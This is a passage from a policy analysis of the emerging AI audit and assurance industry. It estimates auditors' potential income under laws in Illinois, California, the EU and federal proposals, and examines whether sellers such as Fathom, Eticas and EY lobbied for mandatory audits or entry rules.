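In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. It divides the IVO's job in two. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, a third-party auditor would certify that each large developer follows its own framework, and a licensed IVO would assess whether the framework itself is adequate. Only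 "very large" developers would need the IVO, according to a summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50. PolicyRisk, another tracker, reports that the audits would be annual.

These changes would reduce the number of compulsory jobs, which was always going to be small. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, saying that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies".

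If a federal law required audits as Illinois does, a developer would probably buy one audit instead of two. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers. Illinois also lets developers comply through a federal rule that the state has approved, provided that the rule requires audits at least as strict as its own.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, with new language on containing AI models after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House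 floor.

### Europe: wide coverage, few compulsory outsiders

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers far more companies than the Illinois law but requires few of them to use an outside examiner. Its main duties fall on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Before selling such a system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For most uses on the Act's list of high-risk areas, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

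Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need a notified body unless they have fully applied official European standards, in which case they may choose to assess themselves. A delay in writing those standards therefore creates more work for notified bodies. When AI is part of a product that already needs a notified body's approval, as many medical devices do, that approval also covers the AI requirements. A notified body like BSI's Dutch subsidiary therefore mostly gains more hours of work from manufacturers that are already its clients.

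Certificates from notified bodies last up to four years for systems on the high-risk list and up to five for AI in regulated products, although a substantial change to the system can require a new assessment sooner. The bodies also make periodic checks while a certificate is valid. National authorities enforce these duties, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines this large make companies take the assessment seriously, but most companies can still do it without buying an audit.

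Firms in this market have also had to wait for the compulsory work to begin. The duties for systems on the high-risk list were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Firms that hired staff in time for the original dates now have to pay them for an extra 12 to 16 months before that work starts. Consultants and software vendors can sell help with preparation in the meantime, although customers have less reason to hurry.

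The most powerful general-purpose models fall under another part of the Act, and developers can show they comply by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories whose models pose a "systemic risk" agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to running their own tests. Of all these rules, this commitment comes closest to a duty to hire an evaluator such as Apollo.

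However, the code doesn't require a developer to use outside evaluators if it can show that its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The developer is also excused if it searches early enough and finds nobody suitable. A shortage of evaluators can therefore free developers from hiring one, although it would normally also let existing evaluators charge more.

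### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released a voluntary accord with some of the largest AI companies. Its main commitments, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, are that developers will monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Internal teams will deal with the problems they find, and an independent board committee will oversee the findings and the company's response.

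The accord does not specify who is qualified to do the outside assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai, who runs the certifier Schellman, warns that one developer could meet the commitment by paying for months of technical testing and another by paying for a brief review of its policies. Her point holds even though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and could benefit from stricter qualifications.

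The accord is an unreliable source of income for auditors, evaluators and compliance vendors, because a signatory that hires none of them breaks a promise but not a law. It may still produce contracts, since large developers have reputations to protect and some were paying evaluators before it existed. The accord is also useful for marketing. It lets developers choose between an accounting firm, a certifier and a red-teaming company, so each can present its own service as the way to comply.

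### Audit clauses that never became audits

A bill's original wording is a poor guide to auditors' future income. California's legislators have repeatedly proposed compulsory audits, then removed them from the bill or failed to pass it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, reviews the record and concludes that the state had not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI systems.

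| California bill | Audit duty it proposed | Position on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier developers | Yearly outside audit of whether a developer followed its own safety protocol | Became law in 2025 without the audit |
| SB 243, companion chatbots | Regular outside audits, with a public summary | Became law in 2025 without the audit |
| SB 503, bias in health-care AI | Outside audit of developers' systems, with a public summary | Still pending, without the audit |
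| AB 1064, chatbots for children | Regular outside audits in an earlier version | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| AB 1018, automated decisions about people | Outside audit of developers' compliance | Still pending, with the audit |
| AB 2023 and SB 1119, companion chatbots | Yearly outside audit under standards set by the attorney general | Both still pending, with the audit |

A seller that hired staff in 2025 because of the first four bills would have gained no compulsory work from them. The two laws that passed, SB 53 and SB 243, still cost companies money. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write and publish a safety framework, and SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Lawyers and consultants can help with both, but neither law requires anyone to hire an auditor.

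AB 2023 and SB 1119 do not appear to have changed this. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, on 28 October 2026, reviews new laws in California, Illinois and Virginia. The only California laws it lists are SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up standards and a register for auditors but do not require companies to buy audits. The review concentrates on frontier models, so the absence of the two chatbot bills is only weak evidence that they failed, but a cautious seller would not count on income from them. Virginia's new law creates no customers yet either, because it only requires a legislative commission to study how the state might license auditors.

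The committee analysis offers an explanation for the deleted clauses. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, so they had reason to emphasise these problems.

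In *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy*, Miller (2025) reported that only a handful of companies sold independent audits to makers of automated decision tools. Few firms will invest in auditors before a law guarantees demand for audits, but opponents of such a law can cite the shortage of auditors as a reason to reject it.

Illinois shows that an audit clause can survive this problem. Representative Daniel Didech proposed a yearly outside audit in February 2025, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). He then helped carry SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The bill leaves 19 months between the vote and the start of the audit duty, which gives the industry some time to recruit.

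### How much the audits could be worth

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what auditors stand to earn from a law:

**income = covered companies × audits a year × price of an audit × share bought from outsiders**

For Illinois, two of these numbers come from the Act, which requires one audit a year and requires an outsider to do every audit. The number of companies and the price are guesses. Tech Times names four developers for the federal draft, which uses the same thresholds, so four is a reasonable low figure. Six and ten allow for others that may qualify. Nobody has yet done an audit under the Act, so there is no market price. A price of $1 million would pay for five people for four months at $50,000 per person per month.

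The estimate below is for a broad duty, a hypothetical law requiring 10,000 businesses that use AI to be examined every year. The price of $25,000 is near the lower end of the range that CertPro quotes for a first ISO 42001 certificate. An asterisk marks each assumed number.

| Law | Companies | Audits a year | Price | Bought outside | Auditors' yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, low | 4* | 1 | $250,000* | 100% | $1 million |
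| Illinois, middle | 6* | 1 | $1 million* | 100% | $6 million |
| Illinois, high | 10* | 1 | $3 million* | 100% | $30 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | 6* | 2 | $3 million* | 100% | $36 million |
| Broad duty, outsider required | 10,000* | 1* | $25,000* | 100%* | $250 million |
| Broad duty, self-assessment allowed | 10,000* | 1* | $25,000* | 5%* | $12.5 million |

The middle estimate for Illinois is less than half of what METR alone received in 2024. Six developers would each have to pay about $42 million for a yearly audit to generate as much income as the broad duty does when it requires an outsider. Even if the prices in the table are far off, a law aimed only at frontier developers would still create a small market.

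Even a small market can matter a lot to a small firm. A contract worth $1 million a year would change the prospects of the average British AI assurance company but would be minor for KPMG, except perhaps as a way to win other work. Specialists therefore probably have the strongest incentive to campaign for a law like the one in Illinois, though they have less money to spend on campaigning.

The estimates for compulsory audits are more likely to be too high than too low. They assume that every company obeys the law. They also treat all the income as new, although developers already pay for some outside testing and might cut that spending to pay for an audit. But they leave out trial audits, follow-up work and the extra customers a firm might attract by auditing a famous developer.

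The last two rows of the table describe the same companies, frequency and price, but auditors' income differs by a factor of 20 because one law requires an outside auditor and the other lets companies assess themselves. Europe's rules for most high-risk systems resemble the law that allows self-assessment. California's AB 1018 would be closer to the one that requires an outside auditor, although its audit duty falls on the developers of decision systems and not on every business that uses one. New York City's bias-audit law also requires an outside auditor, but only for hiring tools.

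### Which laws pay which sellers

The type of examination that a law requires determines who can sell it.

| Type of duty | Example | Who is likely to earn most |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly check of compliance and controls | Illinois | Audit firms, with technical specialists as subcontractors |
| Judgement on whether safeguards are adequate | Great American AI Act draft | Licensed IVOs with technical staff |
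| Outside evaluation of models | EU code for general-purpose AI | Frontier evaluators and red-teaming firms |
| Product approval | EU rules for many medical devices | Notified bodies |
| Self-assessment and record-keeping | EU rules for most high-risk uses | Software vendors, consultants and law firms |
| Voluntary outside assessment | White House accord | Whichever kind of assessor the developer prefers |

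Self-assessment and record-keeping duties can create a lot of business for firms that never examine an AI system. Suppose the 10,000 companies in the broad estimate have to keep records and assess themselves. If 40% of them subscribe to governance software for $20,000 a year, vendors receive $80 million. If 30% pay lawyers or consultants $15,000 each, those advisers receive $45 million. Auditors receive the $12.5 million shown in the table from the 5% that choose to hire them. All of these percentages and prices are assumptions too.

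On these numbers, vendors and advisers together take in ten times as much as auditors. Auditors would catch up only if half of the companies bought an outside audit, which seems unlikely while the law makes it optional. If legislators made the audit compulsory, auditors would receive $250 million and overtake the vendors and advisers. But the vendors and advisers would probably keep most of their $125 million, because companies would still need records to show the auditor. Software vendors can therefore do well whether or not the law requires an outside audit, but auditors' income depends heavily on that requirement.

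Vendors can also use a law to sell to companies it does not cover. Airia tells businesses that only use AI not to assume the Illinois Act is irrelevant to them. It predicts that the large developers' duties will "flow downstream" through contracts and purchasing requirements, and that companies will need software that automatically produces "audit-ready documentation". Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), a sheet from a technology reseller, lists the Act's deadlines under the heading "Technology by Policy".

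Airia's prediction may come true, since large companies often pass legal obligations on to their suppliers and customers. But the Act does not require businesses that only use AI to keep any records, and a sales pitch is not evidence that anyone has bought the product. If the pitch persuades these businesses, the Act could bring Airia thousands of customers, compared with perhaps ten for auditors.

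## Whether auditors and vendors lobbied for mandatory audits

A firm that would earn money from an audit law is a bootlegger only if it also tried to get the law passed. California is a good place to look for evidence because its legislative committees publish the names of organisations that register support for or opposition to a bill. Two California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, deal directly with AI auditors. Neither requires anyone to buy an audit, but both could make it easier for later laws to do so.

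### Two support lists in California

The register in AB 1405 matters only for audits that some other state law requires. An auditor who joined would pay a fee and accept restrictions in return for a listing that might bring in customers later.

No audit firm appears among the bill's registered supporters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), lists three advocacy groups: Oakland Privacy, the Transparency Coalition and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's July analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), lists Oakland Privacy, the Transparency Coalition and TechEquity Action, another advocacy group. The bill had no outside sponsor. Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL AI, all of which the Assembly committee named, could have registered support.

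The bill's advocates themselves argued that it would create business for auditors. TechEquity Action listed a "new professional sector" of auditors and "high-quality jobs in California" among the bill's benefits. Oakland Privacy expected people to enter the new market without prompting, but thought the state should help them. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the bill would "help promote this burgeoning industry". Unlike Yandle's Baptists, who had no wish to see bootleggers prosper, these groups wanted the auditors to do well, because a duty to be audited is useless if nobody can do the work.

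The list for SB 813 a year later is different. The bill's 2026 version would create a state commission to write standards for AI audits, with a minimum level for legal compliance and a higher "advanced safety standard". The state could designate auditors with proven expertise as IVOs, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls "effectively super-auditors". Companies could choose whether to be assessed against the higher standard.

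| | AB 1405, July 2025 | SB 813, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sponsor | None | Fathom |
| Fathom's lobbying arm | Not listed | Meridian Governance |
| Firms that sell AI audits | None | Eticas |
| Advocacy groups and funders | Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action, Transparency Coalition | Alliance for Secure AI, Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Oakland Privacy, Omidyar Network, Transparency Coalition |
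| Others | None | Little Hoover Commission (a state oversight body), four academics |

Eticas sells AI audits and registered its support for a bill about them, so it meets the test's condition on action. But it was supporting voluntary standards, so its name on this list is not evidence that it lobbied for mandatory audits.

A firm that hoped for mandatory audits would still have had good reason to back both bills. With a state commission and a register in place, the business groups would find it harder to object that the field is immature the next time a legislator proposed a mandate. The Alliance for Secure AI came close to making this argument when it complained in its letter of support that there were no consistent requirements for testing advanced AI and no reliable standards for who may do the testing. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, instead praised SB 813 as "market-based".

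### Fathom and its lobbying arm

Fathom is a charity in San Francisco that promotes independent verification of AI systems. Cause IQ's *Fathom Ai*, a summary of the charity's tax filings, shows revenue of $12.1 million in 2024, nearly all from contributions and none from services. Fathom spent $5.8 million that year. Its grants included $1 million to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and $300,000 to the Aspen Institute.

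American tax law limits how much a charity may lobby. Fathom states in its filing that a separate organisation, Meridian Governance, handles lobbying, and that no lobbying took place in 2024. Meridian has the same tax status as trade associations and chambers of commerce. The separate entries for Fathom and Meridian on the SB 813 list therefore represent one campaign.

Fathom's *Partnerships* says that philanthropists fund Fathom and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier AI developers. The statement does not name the philanthropists, and American charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names. It also covers only the charity, not Meridian. Organisations with Meridian's tax status often get their funding from member businesses' dues, so a full answer to who pays for the lobbying would also require Meridian's accounts.

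In 2025 Fathom stood to earn fees from its own bill. The first version of SB 813 would have required California's attorney general to designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), to certify AI models and applications. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified product could have used the certificate as a defence, unless the harm was intentional. That would have given developers a strong reason to buy one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". Fathom had told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations could qualify, and that it was one of them.

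A charity has no shareholders, but it can charge for services and use the money to grow. The sponsor of this bill expected to be one of a few licensed sellers of a very valuable certificate. This is strong evidence that the sponsor had an interest in the bill and acted on it, and it fits Stigler's account of industries that seek control over entry. However, the bill concerns a voluntary scheme, not mandatory audits.

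The groups best placed to act as Baptists refused to support that version. In April 2025 the only registered supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. CITED and TechEquity Action, which supported AB 1405 that year, opposed SB 813. In a joint letter with the Children's Advocacy Institute, they objected to the legal protection and to handing public authority to private bodies. They also doubted that any American organisation could meet the requirements, "other than perhaps the sponsor".

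Fathom published an open letter from AI academics and researchers supporting what Politico called a "voluntary AI testing bill" (in an item the California State Senate reposted as *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*). Content Engine's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California*, a repost of Fathom's press release, names signatories from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere. Three of them, Gregory Allen, Andrew Hickl and S. Craig Watkins, now appear on Fathom's list of affiliates. The list gives no dates, so they may have become affiliates after signing.

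Legislators then removed most of what would have made the certificate valuable. The Senate committee replaced the near-immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut. It also called for rules requiring MROs to disclose their directors, donors and income from certification. By July 2026, the bill's author had accepted amendments that would make an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A public commission would set the standards, so certifiers would no longer work from their own plans.

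A non-profit can still become an IVO under the 2026 text. The Assembly committee's analysis of that text does not repeat the description of Fathom as a would-be certifier, but Fathom may not have given up on becoming one.

Registered positions on SB 813 are a poor guide to influence. Fathom sponsored the bill throughout, but the clause that would have helped certifiers most was removed. No accounting firm or association appears among the registered supporters or opponents, yet the July 2026 amendments reserved a seat on the commission for a practising accountant and required it to consider standards from accountancy bodies. The Assembly committee attributes the wider set of changes to stakeholder feedback, so someone with an interest in the wording may have been heard without registering a position.

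### From California to Washington

Fathom wants other states to copy California's model. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman said this could produce a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal", in an article quoted in the California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*. Fathom also welcomed Virginia's law on studying IVOs, which passed 84–14 in one chamber and 40–0 in the other. According to Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI*, California's governor issued an order to speed up the implementation of SB 813 after it became law.

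Several companies that sell testing take part in this campaign. Fathom's listed partners include Eticas, BABL AI and Armilla AI, which sells insurance and testing for AI systems. Fathom doesn't explain what partners contribute, so the list alone doesn't show that BABL AI or Armilla AI supports a particular bill. Fathom also employs a Vice President of AI Assurance Provider Services and a Director of Member Services. Those job titles suggest that Fathom serves sellers of assurance as well as studying them.

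In December 2025 a coalition organised by Fathom briefed congressional staff on AI assurance. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* lists seven committees whose staff attended. The panellists were Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs Eticas, Conrad Stosz of the non-profit evaluator Transluce, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the founder of a new institute that promotes outside audits. Brundage argued that the field was badly short of resources. He said the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, has about 800 staff, probably more than the whole AI assurance field. The British government counted 12,500 AI assurance workers in the UK alone, so Brundage must have meant a far narrower group.

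The panel asked for investment and better incentives. Fathom presents independent assurance as a "market-driven" alternative to "heavy-handed mandates". Galdon Clavell told the staff that demand was higher than a year earlier, partly because companies had realised that "no one's going to come tell us what to do" and had stopped waiting for a law.

The briefing, which had a seller of audits on the panel, can fairly be called an attempt to influence Congress. It may not be lobbying in the legal sense, though, and federal disclosures record very little. Congress.wiki, which summarises those disclosures, shows $20,000 over two filings for a client called Fathom, represented by Aquia Group. The site lists the client as a technology company, but its location and interest in AI governance match the charity's. The sum is less than 0.2% of the charity's 2024 revenue. Federal disclosures don't cover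 lobbying of state legislatures, where Fathom has had the most success.

Fathom's voluntary model also appears in compulsory proposals. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* draft relies on IVOs, a concept that the Assembly committee notes it shares with SB 813. Fathom, a charity, writes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that it spent two years developing and testing the model before assessing the recent proposals. Two of its affiliates, Dean Ball and Zach Graves, work at the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that supports the narrower *FRONTIER Act*. These links show how the idea could have spread, but not that Fathom asked anyone to make it compulsory.

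Fathom's earlier submission to California's working group on frontier models, *Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, recommended that developers adopt voluntary standards in exchange for economic incentives, which is consistent with Fathom's position on SB 813. A voluntary certificate with strong enough legal protection could bring in as much money as a mandate, because few developers would want to face lawsuits without it. Whether certification was voluntary or compulsory therefore mattered less in the first version of SB 813 than in the version that became law.

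### What the sellers say they want

Fathom also interviewed people who sell assurance. In its 2026 essay *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, three of them describe what the industry lacks, and none asks for a legal requirement to buy audits.

Shea Brown, who founded BABL AI, would start with accreditation because, he says, clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". He also wants shared testing standards and insurance designed for auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence, has called legal protection for independent evaluators one of the most useful things legislation could provide. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN wants accreditors to supervise the firms that do the checking.

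These are sensible answers to problems that the British government has also described, and they would help the firms that give them. Accreditation would reassure customers and keep out some competitors, which makes it a mild version of the licensing laws that Stigler studied. BABL AI, which has audited AI systems since 2018, would probably find it easier to qualify than a firm founded last year. Legal protection would lower insurance costs for every evaluator, whether its clients hired it voluntarily or because the law required them to.

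Brown expects the law to bring in business. He predicts that legal and risk pressures will "start generating demand pretty soon" and wants firms to be ready. This prediction shows an interest in regulation but not an attempt to obtain it. Fathom's own essay puts more emphasis on the commercial prospects. It cites the global testing, inspection and certification industry, which it values at over $400 billion, as proof of how large a market such institutions can create.

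EY has written a policy paper on the same question, together with the International Federation of Accountants and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants. EY's *AI assessments*, published in 2025, asks policymakers to consider what role "voluntary (or mandated)" assessments can play. It recommends that governments:

- define what an assessment is for and which standard applies
- explain to the public what an assessment can't establish
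- help the market develop enough capacity to do the work well
- endorse standards that are compatible with those of other countries

The paper does not call for mandatory audits, but it advises business leaders to consider buying assessments even where no law requires them. That advice is both a sales argument and a policy argument.

Several of the paper's details would suit accountants. It presents the accountants' international code of ethics as a model for assessors, and its worked example applies one of the profession's assurance standards to ISO 42001. EY could win more work if governments followed this advice without making assessments mandatory. The paper supports its case with public-interest evidence, such as an OECD count of harmful AI incidents that rose from 32 a month in November 2022 to 614 in January 2025. This fits the pattern Yandle and Smith describe, in which a business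 adopts the language of moral campaigners, although the figures may be right and EY's concern may be genuine.

| Source of the request | What it sells | What it asks for | Does it ask for compulsory audits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eticas | Audits | The standards in SB 813, more support for the field | No |
| BABL AI's founder | Audits and training | Accreditation, standards, specialist insurance | No, but he expects the law to create demand |
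| Humane Intelligence's founder | Evaluations | Standards, legal protection for evaluators | No |
| EY and the accounting bodies | Assessments, professional qualifications | Clear standards, help to build the market | Leaves the question open |
| Fathom | No services in 2024 | Voluntary verification with incentives | No |

The table covers particular documents, and the same firms may have asked for more elsewhere. In these documents, the sellers want governments to make their product trustworthy and easy to recognise, and hardly mention forcing anyone to buy it. They have practical reasons to be cautious. A firm that lobbied openly for compulsory audits would be asking for a law that its best potential customers don't want. It would also invite the accusation that it exaggerates risks for money, which could damage an auditor more than most businesses.

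### Standards committees

Sellers also help shape the technical documents that determine what an audit involves, often alongside the companies they would examine. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which is meant to write open specifications for checking AI systems. Its members include Armilla AI and the testing and certification company Nemko, as well as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Siemens. KPMG, along with Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, backs a programme to measure how reliable AI systems are, according to MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026).

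This work can give testing companies a recognised test to sell to many customers, and give developers a say in what it measures. If a later law refers to the specification, the firms that helped write it will already know how to apply it. But because participation is open and voluntary, membership is weaker evidence of a firm's political aims than registered support for a bill.

Standards matter even more in Europe, where they help to decide whether a biometric system needs a notified body. EY's paper says that a committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is also developing a framework for assessing compliance with the Act. People from the industry take part in this work. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* lists Sebastian Hallensleben under both CEN/CENELEC and Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. The working group it lists also includes staff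 from Credo AI and Eticas, several people from Microsoft and a British government official.

Standards bodies need people who know how testing works, and many of those people work for testing companies. This overlap is hard to avoid, but it gives those companies a chance to influence how much work a standard requires. An investigator would need the committee's drafts and comments to show that they had used that chance. Similarly, notified bodies had a clear financial motive to oppose the postponement of the high-risk duties, but that motive alone doesn't show that they did.

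### Illinois

The Illinois Act is the most relevant case because it requires outside audits. Its best-documented corporate support comes from the companies that will have to pay for them. While the Illinois bill awaited the governor's signature, the California Assembly committee named OpenAI and Anthropic as public supporters.

Illinois's own records are the proper test of whether auditors campaigned for the Act, because the summary written in Sacramento had another purpose and does not list everyone who lobbied in Springfield. Illinois keeps a register of lobbyists and lets individuals and organisations file witness slips, short forms that record support for a bill or opposition to it before a hearing. An audit firm could also have helped with the wording without filing anything, as the accountants' gains in California suggest.

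The Act's history makes one version of the bootlegger story less likely. Any auditor who wanted the law did not have to overcome united opposition from the companies it would charge, because two of the best-known had already agreed to it. Their agreement meets Stigler's condition for auditors to succeed, but it also means the audit clause could have passed without any effort from auditors.

### Shared funders and staff

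McCune's complaint about advocacy groups and their donors suggests a less visible way to obtain a rule. A seller can pay someone else to campaign for the rule, or the same donors may fund both the campaigners and the testers.

The clearest case is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit that Brundage launched in January 2026 to promote outside audits of frontier AI. Its founding idea is that AI companies should not grade their own homework, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) puts it. By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), Fathom, and the philanthropic funders Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving, according to AllMind's summary of the Fortune article, published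 under the same title.

AIUC profits from AI assurance, and its gift helps fund AVERI, which argues for more of it. This closely matches Yandle and Smith's third route, in which the bootlegger supports the Baptists. However, the summary does not include a figure for AIUC's share, and AVERI focuses mainly on the safety of the largest developers, while AIUC mostly certifies products that other companies build. AIUC would still gain if customers came to expect outside checks on every AI product. It might have given the money for that reason, or because its founders believe in AVERI's cause.

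Fathom gave money to AVERI. It also lists AVERI as a partner, and Brundage spoke on the panel that Fathom organised. A congressional aide who heard from both groups might have thought they were independent of each other. But the connection is public, and Fathom's money comes from donors, so the arrangement looks more like advocates supporting each other than a seller buying support.

Coefficient Giving funds both advocacy, through AVERI, and measurement, through the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 for general support, about three times what AVERI had raised from all its donors by its launch. Epoch has a policy of not lobbying.

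A donor who worries about AI might well fund both better measurements and a campaign to require them, and would receive no audit fees from either. Shared philanthropic funding is therefore weak evidence of a commercial motive, but it does reduce the number of independent opinions in the debate. If one foundation funds both the research that legislators cite and a group that cites it, the agreement between the research and the group is weaker evidence than it seems.

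Fathom regularly responds to doubts about its independence by saying that it accepts no corporate donations. This addresses the accusation that AI developers or auditors fund the charity, but not its partnerships with sellers or the fees it once hoped to earn as a certifier.

Staff also move between these organisations. Dattani went from METR to AIUC, and Stosz was head of policy at the US AI Safety Institute before he joined Transluce. Such moves are common in a small field and prove little. Posts that offer a say over the rules deserve more attention. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance and a senior adviser to Fathom, has joined a group of AI experts in California, and the governor's order on SB 813 calls for experts to study where independent verification could play a bigger role. If that study recommends compulsory verification, Hadfield may have helped turn Fathom's voluntary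 scheme into a mandate.

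## Who is allowed to audit: registration, licences and the accountants' claim

A law can raise an auditor's income without creating any new customers if it limits who else may do the work. Stigler thought control over entry was one of the four things industries want from the state. California adopted entry rules for AI auditors on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 will stop unregistered people from selling certain AI audits, and SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Licensed accountants got better terms from the two laws than any other kind of seller.

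### How entry rules affect fees and quality

Entry rules differ in strength. Under registration, anyone who supplies the required information and pays the fee can practise. Certification gives a title or badge to practitioners who meet a standard, but others can still do the same work without it. A licence reserves the work for those who meet the standard.

A licence can be worth more to a firm than the audit mandate. Suppose twenty firms share six audits a year at $1 million each, the middle estimate for Illinois, and so take in $300,000 each on average. If a licence then excludes sixteen of them and the other four raise their price to $1.5 million, those four take in an average of $2.25 million each. The developers' total bill rises by half, from $6 million to $9 million, while each remaining firm's income rises more than sevenfold. Most of that gain comes from having fewer rivals, since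 the four would take in $1.5 million each even at the old price. The number of firms and the higher price are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a few firms divide a small market.

The cost to the public depends partly on whether the audits are compulsory. If they are, the six developers buy six audits at either price, and the extra $3 million mostly moves from developers to auditors. If they are voluntary, some companies will skip them when fees rise, so a licence meant to improve audits may reduce their number.

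The argument for a licence is that customers can't easily tell a good auditor from a bad one, as the British government and the founder of BABL AI have observed. A licensing body can refuse incompetent applicants and expel dishonest ones. The argument is stronger for AI audits than for haircuts, because a careless audit mostly endangers people who didn't choose or pay the auditor. In the example above, the extra $3 million a year would be worth paying if the licence cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points. But a licence can only reduce that risk if the licensing standard measures something that makes audits better, and there is little agreement yet on what that is.

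### What California enacted

Under SB 813 as signed, an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, chooses IVOs. It has until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements and criteria for them. The signed version drops the seven-member standards commission and the two tiers of standards that were in the July version of the bill.

An applicant will have to show that it is qualified and propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it examines. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending IVOs and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

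The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for every industry that uses AI. Dropping the commission met that objection but also removed features that public-interest supporters had praised. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Alliance for Secure AI particularly liked the standing body that would write the standards and the higher tier that would let careful developers prove they had exceeded the minimum. Under the signed law, the seller proposes the method and the state decides whether it is good enough. This is closer to Fathom's 2025 plan than to the July bill, although the law lacks the protection from lawsuits that would have made a certificate very valuable.

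IVO status is a form of certification, so auditors can still work without it. SB 813 expressly does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing, deploying or operating an AI system, and the California Senate press release on the signing calls the framework voluntary. IVOs also don't have to check compliance with state law, so a technical evaluator such as Apollo could apparently seek the designation without becoming a compliance auditor.

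AB 1405 is stricter. The Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering. The signed bill covers any audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, whether or not the audit itself was required. The 2025 version covered only audits that a state statute required.

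That change gives the registry a market from its first day. SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to follow a published safety framework but doesn't require an audit. If a developer voluntarily hires a firm in 2029 to check whether its controls satisfy SB 53, the firm will have to be on the registry. A general red-teaming exercise probably falls outside the rule. An ISO 42001 inspection may also fall outside it, unless the client wants the inspection as evidence of compliance with a California law. The agency can adopt regulations that may settle such cases.

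AB 1405 places duties on auditors and on the state, and doesn't require anyone to buy an audit. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", but these apply to people who choose to sell audits.

To register under AB 1405, an auditor must provide its contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a short description of its services and a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies. It does not have to pass an exam or meet a minimum level of education or experience. Once registered, a firm must use competent staff, follow widely recognised standards where they exist, describe the limits of each audit in its report and keep its records for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove a firm from the registry after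 giving it a chance to respond.

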